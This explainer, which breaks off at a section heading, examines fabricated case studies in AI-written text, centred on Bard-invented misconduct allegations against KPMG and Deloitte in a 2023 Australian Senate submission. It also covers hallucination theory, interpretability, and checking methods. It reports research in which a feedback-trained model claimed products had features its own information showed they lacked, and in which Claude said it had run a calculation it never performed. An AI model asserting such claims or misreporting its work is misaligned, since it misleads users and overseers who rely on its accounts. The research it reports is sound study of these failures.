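# Fabricated case studies in AI-written explainers: how they arise, who believes them and where they go

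## What a fabricated case study is and why examples matter

A fabricated case study is an account of a particular event, person or organisation that a text presents as real, though its central facts are invented. The people or organisations in it may well exist. Such accounts appear in explainers, which are articles, report sections, lessons, chatbot answers and other texts meant to make a subject understandable. Writers invented cases long before computers existed. But language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often add a specific real-world example when asked to explain something, and some of these examples are made up.

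A set of fabricated case studies reached the Australian parliament in 2023. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services was looking into the ethics of auditors and consultants. A group of accounting academics wrote to it in favour of tighter regulation, including a break-up of the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). One of the academics, James Guthrie, an emeritus professor at Macquarie University, had started using Google's chatbot Bard (since renamed Gemini) that week. According to The Guardian's *Australian academics apologise for false AI-generated allegations against big four consultancy firms* (2023), Bard generated several case studies of misconduct that went into the submission.

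The academics' allegations were specific but false. They wrote that KPMG had been complicit in a "KPMG 7-Eleven wage theft scandal" that led several partners to resign, and had audited the Commonwealth Bank during a financial planning scandal. They accused Deloitte of advising National Australia Bank on a scheme that defrauded customers of millions of dollars, and of falsifying the accounts of the cake chain Patisserie Valerie. They also wrote that the liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed building company, were suing Deloitte over its audits. Consultancy.com.au's *Senate publishes false KPMG and Deloitte claims invented by AI* (2023) reports that KPMG's only work for 7-Eleven was a data integration project, that Grant Thornton audited Patisserie Valerie, and that Deloitte was Probuild's administrator and never its auditor.

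Nobody in parliament noticed the error. Senator Richard Colbeck, who chaired a separate inquiry into consultants, later told a hearing that it surfaced only when the accused party read the published text and objected. He said committee staff have little capacity to check submissions. iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'* also reports that the Senate's clerk, Richard Pye, thought the contents had "seemed plausible". Once the submission was published, parliamentary privilege protected it from defamation suits, so the firms could only write in and deny the claims.

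KPMG Australia's chief executive, Andrew Yates, complained to the committee, and the firm also wrote to the academics' employers. Guthrie took responsibility in a letter of apology that cleared his colleagues, and they named his use of Bard as the cause in their revised text, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. The committee referred the matter to the Senate clerk and warned of risks to the integrity of its process, according to Proactive Investors' *KPMG complains about AI false accusations* (2023). The official record, Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1*, lists two submissions by Guthrie and colleagues as superseded, with replies from the firms beside each.

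### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "In 2018 a hospital in", the model might give "Boston" a probability of 6% and "Leeds" 2% (illustrative figures), with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. If the program picks "Leeds", every later probability depends on that choice, so the story that follows will fit a hospital in Leeds. It will read smoothly and include details such as a department and a percentage, but this process never consults a record of what any hospital in Leeds did.

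The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, called its training corpus. It learns many facts this way, and also what a case study looks like, with a year and a place, a problem, a remedy and a number. Post-training then uses examples, ratings or automatic rewards to shape the model's answers, turning a text predictor into a system that answers questions. Many chatbots add retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to use while it writes.

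Researchers call a plausible but false or unsupported statement from a language model a hallucination. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on how such errors differ from human misinformation, notes that retrieval improves accuracy but hallucinations persist. A fabricated case study is a hallucination when a model is its source, but findings about other kinds of hallucination don't automatically apply to it. In September 2026, for instance, Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026) relayed a Guardian investigation that had found at least 39 documents before Australian parliamentarians with misreported research or invented references. That count doesn't show how many of the documents also contained an invented event, which would be harder to establish because readers can look up a reference in a catalogue, but there is no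 comparable catalogue of events.

### Five kinds of invented case

The specimens below are all inventions on one theme, hygiene in hospitals, so that the differences between them stand out.

| Kind | Specimen | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real organisation, invented deeds | Made up: "In 2018 the Mayo Clinic halved its wound infections by fitting a bell to every hand-gel dispenser." | The clinic exists. The bells do not. |
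| Invented organisation or person | Made up: "Dr Ilse Varnholt of Brackwater Infirmary halved wound infections by fitting a bell to every hand-gel dispenser." | There is no such doctor and no such infirmary. |
| Anonymous case | Made up: "A mid-sized hospital halved its wound infections by fitting a bell to every hand-gel dispenser." | Nobody can tell which hospital to ask. |
| Real case, altered details | Partly made up: "In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at Vienna's General Hospital boil their instruments, and deaths on the maternity ward fell." | He had them wash their hands in chlorinated lime. |
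| Hypothetical example that has lost its label | Made up: "Maria, a ward sister, moved the gel next to the door handle, and infections fell within a month." | The first draft began "Imagine a ward sister called Maria". |

The Australian submission held at least two of these kinds. One story attributed an invented joint scandal to Deloitte and NAB, which makes it a case of real organisations with invented deeds. KPMG was later accused of misdescribing others. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said...* recounts how it withdrew a report after several organisations disputed what it had written about them. The Probuild story is closer to the Semmelweis example, because the company did collapse and Deloitte was involved, but in a different role.

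An altered detail makes a case study fabricated only if the detail is central to what the case is meant to show. Dating Semmelweis's handwashing reform to 1848 instead of 1847 is an ordinary slip, because the case still shows why clean hands matter. But if an explainer turns the administrator of a bankrupt company into its negligent auditor, the case is fabricated, because the accusation rests entirely on that change.

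Invented organisations also appear in public documents. The Guardian's *Queensland anti-renewables group cited nonexistent papers in inquiry submissions using AI* (2025) reports that a conservation charity's submissions to state and federal inquiries named a windfarm and government authorities that do not exist.

A label can be lost in several ways. A model may write "imagine" in one paragraph and refer to Maria as if she were real three paragraphs later, an editor may cut the word to save space, or a reader may copy the story without its introduction. Retrieval can also drop the label. Shao mentions a February 2025 incident in which Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's piece about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. A person had made up the story, and the summary left out that it was a joke.

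### False, unsupported and unverifiable

A claim in a case study can fail a check in three ways. It is false if the evidence contradicts it. It is unsupported if the source cited for it does not back it up, though it may still be true and the writer may merely have cited the wrong page. It is unverifiable if nothing a checker could reasonably consult either supports or refutes it.

Most case studies have to be split into atomic claims, single statements that can be checked separately, before any of these words fits. The Probuild story contains at least three: that Probuild collapsed, that Deloitte audited it, and that its liquidators were suing Deloitte over the audits. Probuild did collapse, but Deloitte did not audit it, and Deloitte's general counsel, Tala Bennett, told the Senate that there was no such lawsuit. Calling the whole story "false" is fair as a verdict on the accusation, but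 it hides that a quick search would have confirmed the collapse and might have reassured a hurried reader about the rest.

The anonymous case is the hardest of the five to refute. The Australian error came to light because KPMG and Deloitte found their own names in a public document, knew what they had and hadn't audited, and had every reason to complain. If Bard had written "a large accounting firm" instead, neither firm would have recognised itself. The false story would quite possibly still be on the parliamentary website, and it would have supported the argument almost as well.

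Claims about unnamed organisations are also logically harder to refute. "The Mayo Clinic did this" is a claim about one institution, and that institution's records can disprove it. "A mid-sized hospital did this" means that at least one such hospital did it, somewhere, in some year. A single match would confirm it, but to refute it a checker would have to rule out every mid-sized hospital in the world, including those that never publish anything about their gel dispensers. Invented organisations fall in between. A windfarm should leave planning documents and a grid connection behind it, so a search that finds nothing is good evidence against the windfarm, but almost none against an unnamed hospital, because the checker doesn't know where to look for its traces.

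Finding a real event that matches a case study would not by itself prove that the case study is genuine. If a model made up a story about a hospital fitting bells to its dispensers, the story is still fabricated even if some hospital once did this, and the match is a coincidence.

Some definitions of misinformation don't cover every fabricated case study. Shao, following earlier work in communication research, defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence. The Deloitte stories clearly fit this definition, but an invented story about an unnamed hospital doesn't, because no available evidence contradicts it. A fact-checker who marks only contradictions would leave that story unmarked.

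Anonymity alone doesn't make a case study suspicious. Doctors disguise patients and business schools disguise companies, for good reasons, but the author knows the real identity and could tell an editor in confidence. When a model describes an unnamed hospital, there may be no real case behind the description, and readers can't tell from the text whether there is.

### What an example does in an argument

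An example can illustrate an idea, prove that something is possible, or serve as evidence of how common or effective something is. Explainers switch between these uses without warning, often within a sentence.

An example that only illustrates an idea hardly needs to be true. The bell on the dispenser conveys the idea of a well-timed prompt whether or not any hospital bought one, and an invented example can be clearer than a real one because the writer leaves out distracting details. An example meant to prove that something is possible must be real, but one is enough. If one hospital did halve its infections with bells, then it can be done. When a true case is offered as evidence of how common or effective something is, the reader also needs to know how the writer found it and how many hospitals bought bells and saw no change. Even genuine success stories are weak evidence here, because people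 write up failures less often.

A little arithmetic shows why the invented case drops out. The odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, is:

odds after the story = odds before × P(story | bells work) ÷ P(story | bells don't work)

Suppose a reader picks a hospital at random from those with bells and finds that infections there have fallen. If this would happen 60% of the time when bells work and 20% of the time when they don't (hypothetical numbers), the likelihood ratio is 3, and a reader who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1. If a model would have written the same success story whether or not bells work, the ratio is 1 and the reader's odds should not change. Models may write success stories more readily about methods that work, since they were trained on the medical literature. But any evidence is then in the literature, and a made-up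 hospital is a poor way to report it.

The same distinction applies to Guthrie's apology. He called the errors "regrettable" and maintained that the group's substantive arguments and recommendations remained important. That defence holds if the scandals only illustrated a case that rested on other evidence, and other evidence was available, since PwC's misconduct over government tax plans was real. The defence is weaker if the scandals were meant to show that auditors misbehave often enough to justify breaking up their firms, because Bard's invented stories are not evidence of that.

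Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, described the general mistake well before chatbots could make it. Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, kept meeting people who answered talk of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They didn't believe the films. They used them, he argues, "not as a prophecy, but as an illustrative historical case", much as someone might bring up the fall of an Italian city-state. (The city-state in his essay, Piccolo, is itself made up, and he relies on the reader to see that.)

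Yudkowsky argues that an author can't write "I don't know" where a detail should go, so the author has to choose one path for the story and fill it with details that no evidence selected. He parodies the alternative with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Similarly, a language model computes a spread of probabilities at every step but prints only one word, so the reader sees the sword without its probability.

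Yudkowsky's other point is that when a question has a huge number of possible answers, most of the evidence is needed just to find an answer worth considering. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Somebody who starts by asking "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has jumped to a 100-bit proposition without the 98 bits needed to single it out. An invented case study in an explainer has a similar effect, because the reader starts by wondering whether bells would work on her own wards and overlooks the dozens of other things a hospital might try. It also lacks the posters and actors that mark a film as fiction, so she has no sign that she should discount it. Yudkowsky supports his account of the psychology mostly with anecdotes, including some about his own lapses, so experiments on how readers judge invented cases are a better guide to the size of the effect.

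Taken too broadly, the essay would condemn a good deal of sound reasoning, including thought experiments, which are fictions. Bertrand Russell imagined a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. The man has a true belief and a decent reason for it, yet most people would hesitate to say that he knows the time, which is a real objection to defining knowledge as true belief with a good reason. The claim under test is about what a word covers, so an imaginable case is enough to test it, though it would not be evidence of how many clocks have stopped. Teaching cases are legitimate on similar grounds. A law lecturer's quarrelling neighbours and a nursing tutor's made-up patient let students practise a method, and everyone in the room knows that they are invented. But an invented case cannot prove that something can be done in the world as it is.

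People can disagree about where illustration stops and evidence begins, even when a story is openly fictional. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, devotes one of its three parts to the story of an imaginary AI called Sable. The critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers parables and vague theory where a reader would expect evidence. A defender can answer that the story illustrates an argument made elsewhere in the book. Readers can test that answer by setting Sable aside and judging the rest, because Yudkowsky and Soares say openly that the story is fiction. The committee's staff could not do the same with the NAB scandal, which was not labelled as fiction.

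## Why language models write invented cases

Language models sometimes repeat falsehoods from their training data, since any large corpus includes rumours and mistakes. But the stories in James Guthrie's submission probably weren't copied, because nobody seems to have accused Deloitte of a negligent audit at Probuild before Bard did. Models can evidently invent falsehoods too, and there is a mathematical argument that they would do so even if every sentence in the training corpus were true.

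### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays to illustrate their argument. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Birthdays are a good example for the argument because they follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling and grammar from regularities across millions of sentences, but it can learn a person's birthday only from a text that states it, because nothing else about the person reveals the date.

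The argument depends on how many facts of this kind appear only once in the training data. A question is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it (an "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer). The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. Suppose a corpus has ten statements about birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and two come from the obituaries of two people who appear nowhere else. The singleton rate is 2 in 10, or 20%, although those two people are half of the people in the corpus.

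The share of singletons indicates how much is missing from the corpus. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird will be a new species is about one in five. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. By the same reasoning, a singleton rate of 20% for birthdays implies that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the corpus never gave.

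To find out what a model does about those people, Kalai and colleagues turn it into a sorter. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as they occur in real text, and half are random falsehoods. The sorter accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. They then prove that:

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

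Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

In the birthday example, suppose the sorter accepts every birthday in the corpus and rejects everything else. It will wrongly reject the true birthdays of the people missing from the corpus, which make up 20% of the true half of the test and so 10% of the whole. Doubling that gives 20%, which is also the probability a calibrated model has to put on statements the sorter rejected. The model gives the accepted birthdays the other 80%, as real text does. Among the rejected statements, wrong dates outnumber right ones by 364 to 1.

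For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a floor under the error rate that holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, |E| is the number of wrong answers to a single question, which is 364 for a birthday. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the floor is 7.7% for a million training examples, 18.0% for a hundred million and 19.3% for ten billion. For ten thousand examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, which is more than the singleton rate, so the formula sets no floor. The paper also describes a calibrated procedure whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate, so no one could raise the floor by much.

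The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that people ask about each fact as often as it comes up in training, that each question has one right answer, and that nothing else in the data hints at that answer. Real training data do contain errors, which should only make matters worse. The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated, as a weather forecaster is if it rains on 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration, because a model whose probabilities are systematically off could lower its training loss by rescaling them.

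More data may not help much. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) points to the heavy tail of language. Many things each appear very rarely, so a bigger corpus keeps adding new ones that appear only once. The paper's simplified model, which treats words one at a time, suggests that the share of these one-offs shrinks more slowly for encyclopedia articles and stories than for programming problems. Case studies look more like encyclopedia articles and stories.

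Researchers are still developing the mathematics. *Innovation* (2026) separates whether a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from how often it does. An earlier version of the bound, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough compared with what it leaves out, and *Innovation* strengthens the result on whether hallucination must occur. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the same bound, calls the singleton rate the "monofact rate", and keeps the condition that the model must be well calibrated.

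A model can avoid the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a database of stored answers with a calculator attached, which never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to any question it can't answer. Such a system isn't calibrated, since it declines far more often than ordinary text does. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point for a general audience.

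*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that a system facing unbounded time, space and tasks must generalise from a finite past, which can't guarantee that it will be right in future. The disagreement depends on whether the system may decline to answer. A system that must attempt everything will sometimes be wrong, but a model writing an explainer doesn't have to, because it can nearly always leave out a particular example.

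Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work that appeared in *Nature*, name "one-off details" as facts that lead to unavoidable errors in pretrained models. A handwashing trial at a small hospital may well appear in only one report, and its year, ward and percentage are as arbitrary as a birthday. Whether handwashing worked is less arbitrary, because a model can learn from other texts that clean hands prevent infections. So the theory explains quite well why models get details wrong in obscure cases, but less well why a model would bring up a case that nobody has ever reported.

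### Asking for an example

Unlike a question about someone's birthday, a request for "a hospital that cut infections with a simple reminder" lets the model choose the subject. This ought to make the task easier, because many answers are right and the model could pick the case that its training data cover best. The floor based on singletons doesn't apply, because it assumes one right answer per question. The more general bound about sorting still does, provided that false stories vastly outnumber true ones, which they surely do.

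A case study also has many details that a model can get wrong. Kalai and colleagues discuss open-ended requests only briefly, and suggest counting a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. Suppose a model has learned a real case imperfectly and gets each of five details right 80% of the time, independently. It will get all five right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

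That covers half-remembered cases. There is also a plausible account of wholly invented ones, though it is an inference that Kalai and colleagues did not test. Suppose the model has just written that small reminders change habits, and the next paragraph has to support that point. The story's outcome is then settled before its details, such as the hospital where it takes place. The model fills in the usual parts of a case study one likely word at a time, and no step requires that the whole combination ever occurred.

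Some evidence suggests that models settle on an ending first. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it writes. In rhyming verse, the model chose the rhyming word before writing the line that led to it. When researchers gave it a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce steps that led there. A moral already stated in a paragraph resembles such a hint, but writing a case study is a fairly different task from writing verse or doing arithmetic.

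Models sometimes do tell the Semmelweis story, but a model that told only that story would be no use to a reader who had asked about gel dispensers. Theorists have studied this tension between being right and being varied. Kalai and colleagues summarise earlier proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either hallucinate or fail to produce the full range of valid responses. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) adds that narrowing the range doesn't always help. For any hallucination rate above zero, there is a collection of languages that no algorithm can generate at a lower rate, however few of the valid strings the algorithm covers. These "languages" are abstract sets of strings, so the results show that such trade-offs can exist, but not how steep they are for a chatbot.

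*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested more closely what models do when a request for code relies on something impossible or made up. Confident fabrication was the most common form of hallucination for every model. The responses included details typical of real documentation, such as a version number, a quotation from a vendor's manual or a troubleshooting table. Models seem to do the same thing when they add a year and a percentage to an invented case study, although a request for code usually names the nonexistent thing and a request for an example often doesn't.

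*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) classifies such additions as "fabricated specificities", which appear when a user asks for more detail than the data support, as in a biography of an obscure person. According to the paper, the model is built to produce coherent text, so it fills the gap with something coherent. This argument is theoretical, but it suggests that models should invent examples more often when users ask for narrower ones, which could be tested.

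### Known and unknown names

When a model has no information about a hospital, something inside it may register the lack. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that this happens at least for the names they tested. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

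They then examined the models' internal states with sparse autoencoders. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder breaks that list into a few active components, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. One component was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The "unknown" component responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". It also tended to respond to songs released after the models' training.

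These components affect whether the model answers a question. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown names. When they boosted the "unknown" component, the model declined to answer almost every time, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the component from the model's weights, it declined much less often. Boosting the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

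Part of the mechanism involves attention, the operation that moves information from one word to another in a model. Certain parts of the network retrieve facts about a name and move them to the position where the answer will go. The "unknown" component suppresses these parts' attention to the name.

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that makes the model say it doesn't have enough information is on by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan switches it off. The model didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the circuit stayed on and Claude declined to say what sport he played. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude fairly consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

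The same thing can happen without tampering when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Recognition alone can be enough to switch off the default refusal. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher.

These findings suggest that models can invent some kinds of case study more easily than others, though the experiments didn't test this. The check should fail to stop an invented story about the Mayo Clinic, because the name is so familiar, or one about "a mid-sized hospital", because there is no name to check. An invented doctor's name should trigger the "unknown" component, but probably too late. In the experiments, the name was in the question, so the model could decline before it started answering. When a user asks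 for an example, the name first appears in the middle of the model's own sentence. In another test, a trick led Claude to start giving instructions for a bomb, and Anthropic found that Claude's tendency to keep the sentence coherent delayed its refusal until the sentence ended.

Both sets of findings have limits. Ferrando and colleagues worked with small models, and Anthropic estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. Newer and larger models may also have better checks. Still, the experiments show that a model can have a usable internal signal about gaps in its knowledge and invent an answer anyway.

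### What post-training rewards

Post-training teaches models to act on that signal to some extent. Ferrando and colleagues cite Google's report on Gemma 2, which says that training on examples that encourage refusals improved the model's factual accuracy. But other parts of post-training have the opposite effect.

One reason language models invent cases is the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

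Accuracy scores can favor models that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet its accuracy score was slightly lower, according to Kalai and colleagues. They also tested a safeguard on four leading models from late 2025, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. It reduced both errors and accuracy in every model, so a developer who picks models by accuracy would have reason to leave it out. Scoring rules that reward declining would change this. None of these questions asked for an example, so the results apply to case studies only if a habit of guessing carries over from short answers to long ones.

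Human feedback may matter more for explainers. Raters usually compare two answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well with that second model. In *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical paper with no new measurements, DeVilling (2025) argues that raters prefer complete and confident answers and mark down admissions of doubt. A rater choosing between an answer that describes a 40% improvement at a named hospital and the answer "I don't know of a documented case" may well prefer the first, and is unlikely to check whether the case is real.

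Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in *Machine Bullshit*. In their imaginary shop, an AI assistant helps a customer choose a product with a desired feature. The assistant has private information that may show that the cheapest product has the feature, show that it doesn't, or leave the question open. They counted how often Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, claimed that the product had the feature before and after training on feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

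| Assistant's private information | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row comes closest to an invented case, because the model lacked the fact and made up a pleasing one. Customers gave more than 80% of the answers the top rating, which was 48% more than before.

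The researchers also looked for "unverified claims", meaning confident statements without evidence. These rose by 55.6% in the shop, by 9.4% on a second test with 2,400 scenarios for a hundred kinds of AI assistant, and by 4.2% on a test of political neutrality. The model had trained in the shop setting, so the two smaller figures are a better guide to what might happen elsewhere. They are also less certain, because another AI model did the labelling. Its labels matched those of the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the human judges agreed with one another barely more often than chance would predict.

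The role a prompt gives the model also mattered. When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both the customer and a company with its own interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People who ask a chatbot to help argue a case, as Guthrie did, may face a similar risk, though a sales conflict isn't quite the same as a policy submission.

The shop experiment shows what a reward for instant satisfaction can do to a small model, but large developers train commercial chatbots with a mixture of rewards, some of which favour accuracy. Kalai and colleagues list studies in which training on human feedback reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. However, raters can catch a common misconception more easily than an invented hospital. Feedback probably corrects the errors that raters can recognise and does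 less about those they can't, such as an unfamiliar case study with precise figures.

### When a search finds nearly the right case

Retrieval helps when a suitable case exists but the model has too little information about it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they point out that the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search doesn't find enough information.

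Suppose a user asks for an example of a hospital that fitted bells to its gel dispensers, and the model's search finds only one that fitted lights. The model could describe the lights, report that it found no bells, or describe the real hospital but replace the lights with bells. The last option matches the request best and comes with a genuine source. An editor who follows the link will find a real hospital, a real dispenser and a real fall in infections, and may stop reading before reaching the mention of lights. KPMG's withdrawn report may be an example of real cases being altered in this way. Organisations named in it disputed what the firm had written about them.

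*Refusing the Impossible* documents the programming equivalent. In 18% of the hallucinations about plausible but nonexistent things, the model wrote ordinary, real code and attached the fictional name to it. Looking the name up in a registry, the usual defence against invented software, doesn't catch these. The hardest to catch were answers that solved a different real problem from the one the user posed, because the code works.

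Some models gave a warning but went ahead anyway. The models that hallucinated least were the most likely to do this, although the correlation was modest (−0.46, p = 0.06). In an explainer, the warning might be a phrase like "a similar approach", which a later edit could easily remove.

Retrieval probably changes what kinds of cases models invent, as well as how many. A search gives the model real names, so the inventions should shift from imaginary hospitals to false accounts of what real organisations did. That would be worse for the organisations but somewhat better for checkers, because a claim that its cited source doesn't support is easier to deal with than a claim with no source.

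### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

People disagree about what to call these inventions, and the names imply different causes. "Hallucination" is the standard term, though Kalai and colleagues say it differs fundamentally from the human experience. A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, which suggests a breakdown in a system that normally perceives correctly, but a language model writes true and false sentences by the same process. Researchers use the word to describe the output, and it is very little help in predicting when a model will invent something.

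"Confabulation" comes from the study of memory. Patients who confabulate fill gaps in their memory with false material, without intending to deceive anyone. If models do the same, inventions should cluster where the training data are thin, and supplying the missing facts should reduce them. The singleton rate, the benefits of retrieval and the misfiring recognition circuit all fit this. Anthropic also uses the verb "confabulate" for what Claude does once its default refusal is off.

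The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech made without regard to whether it is true, unlike a lie, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Anthropic uses the word for a case in which Claude couldn't work out the cosine of a large number, gave an answer and said it had run a calculation, of which the researchers found no trace. If this description fits language models, inventions should become more common as models are rewarded more for pleasing people, and should occur even when the model has the correct information.

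The shop experiment allows some comparison between the last two explanations. After training, the model claimed that the product had the feature in 67.9% of cases where its own information showed that it didn't. Confabulation can't account for those claims, because no information was missing. The rate was higher, at 84.5%, when the information was missing, so missing information seems to matter too.

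Liang and colleagues tried to measure indifference to truth. Their Bullshit Index compares the probability a model assigns to a statement in a multiple-choice question with whether it asserts that statement to a customer. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the two. It is near 0 when the model's assertions consistently match its estimates or consistently contradict them, as a liar's would, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 after training on feedback. The model's estimates changed much less, so training had made it more indifferent to the truth without making it much worse at judging what was true.

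People disagree about whether a program can be indifferent to anything. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, who also call such output bullshit, blame the designers' intent because they hold that AI has no beliefs. DeVilling calls it "bullshit without bullshitter" and attributes the indifference to a reward that tracks how an answer comes across. The dispute hardly matters to an editor, because on either view confident prose is a poor guide to whether a case is real.

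A more useful test would be to look inside a model while it writes an invented case. If the component for known names is active when it should not be, the invention is closer to confabulation. If the component for unknown names is active and the model continues the story anyway, "bullshit" is the better word. Ferrando and colleagues found a hint of the second pattern in a chat version of Gemma, where a component associated with unknown and undisclosed information was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It separated the two only moderately well, scoring 73 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the answers were about films, cities and songs rather than case studies. An invented hospital could involve both mechanisms if a familiar name switches off the refusal and a reward for vivid detail leads the model to make up the rest.

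## How to check a single case study

An editor can check a case study even though she often doesn't know whether a model wrote it and couldn't look inside the model if one did. The steps below run roughly from least to most effort, and she can stop as soon as a central claim has clearly failed.

| Step | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the case into atomic claims | What would have to be true | Whether any of it is |
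| 2. Establish that the named parties exist | That a story about an invented person or organisation is fabricated | What a real organisation did |
| 3. Find the earliest source | Whether ten articles are ten accounts or copies of one | Whether the earliest account is right |
| 4. Test the source against each claim | Whether the source gave the writer grounds for the claim | Whether the claim is true on other grounds |
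| 5. Test dates and feasibility | That some claims can't be true as told | Whether a possible event happened |
| 6. Ask the named party | Often, whether it happened | Anything the party doesn't know or won't discuss |
| 7. Record a verdict | What the next checker needn't repeat | Evidence that turns up later |

KPMG's withdrawn report *Total Experience* (2025) is a good one to practise on, because its text, its endnotes and an outside audit are all public. The report is about agentic AI, which takes actions by itself instead of only answering questions. It combines a survey of customers in 16 countries and regions with short case studies of companies in each, and the case studies have 45 endnotes. The audit, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, is by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and faulty citations and so had a commercial reason to find them.

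### Splitting the story into claims

KPMG's case study of Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, contains four claims that somebody could check:

- Verbund uses AI agents to analyse energy demand, weather forecasts and grid conditions.
- The agents shift power between solar, hydro and stored energy by themselves.
- Verbund runs a service that connects households, storage providers, smart appliances and electric cars.
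- AI automatically optimises energy use across that service.

KPMG added that this makes Verbund a "sustainability partner", which is advertising and too vague to test.

Different claims in the same sentence can get different verdicts. KPMG described Sara, an assistant at the airline Emirates, as a "mobile chatbot" that can talk to passengers and change their flights. GPTZero rated "mobile chatbot" false because Sara is a robot, and the claim about changing flights false because Sara can't alter bookings. It rated the claim about talking to passengers partly true. The checker also has to decide what the words mean. KPMG called Sara "physical AI" in the same sentence, so by "mobile" it may have meant that Sara moves around.

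A checker can also split a story too finely. A railway may have a travel app and use AI without using AI in the app. A checker who tests only whether the railway has an app and whether it uses AI will pass both claims and miss the invented one, so the list of claims has to include that the app uses AI.

Finally, the checker should mark the claims that matter most. In a report on agentic AI, those are the claims about AI agents. If they fail the check, confirming that the company exists and sells electricity does little to support the case study.

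### Checking that the parties exist

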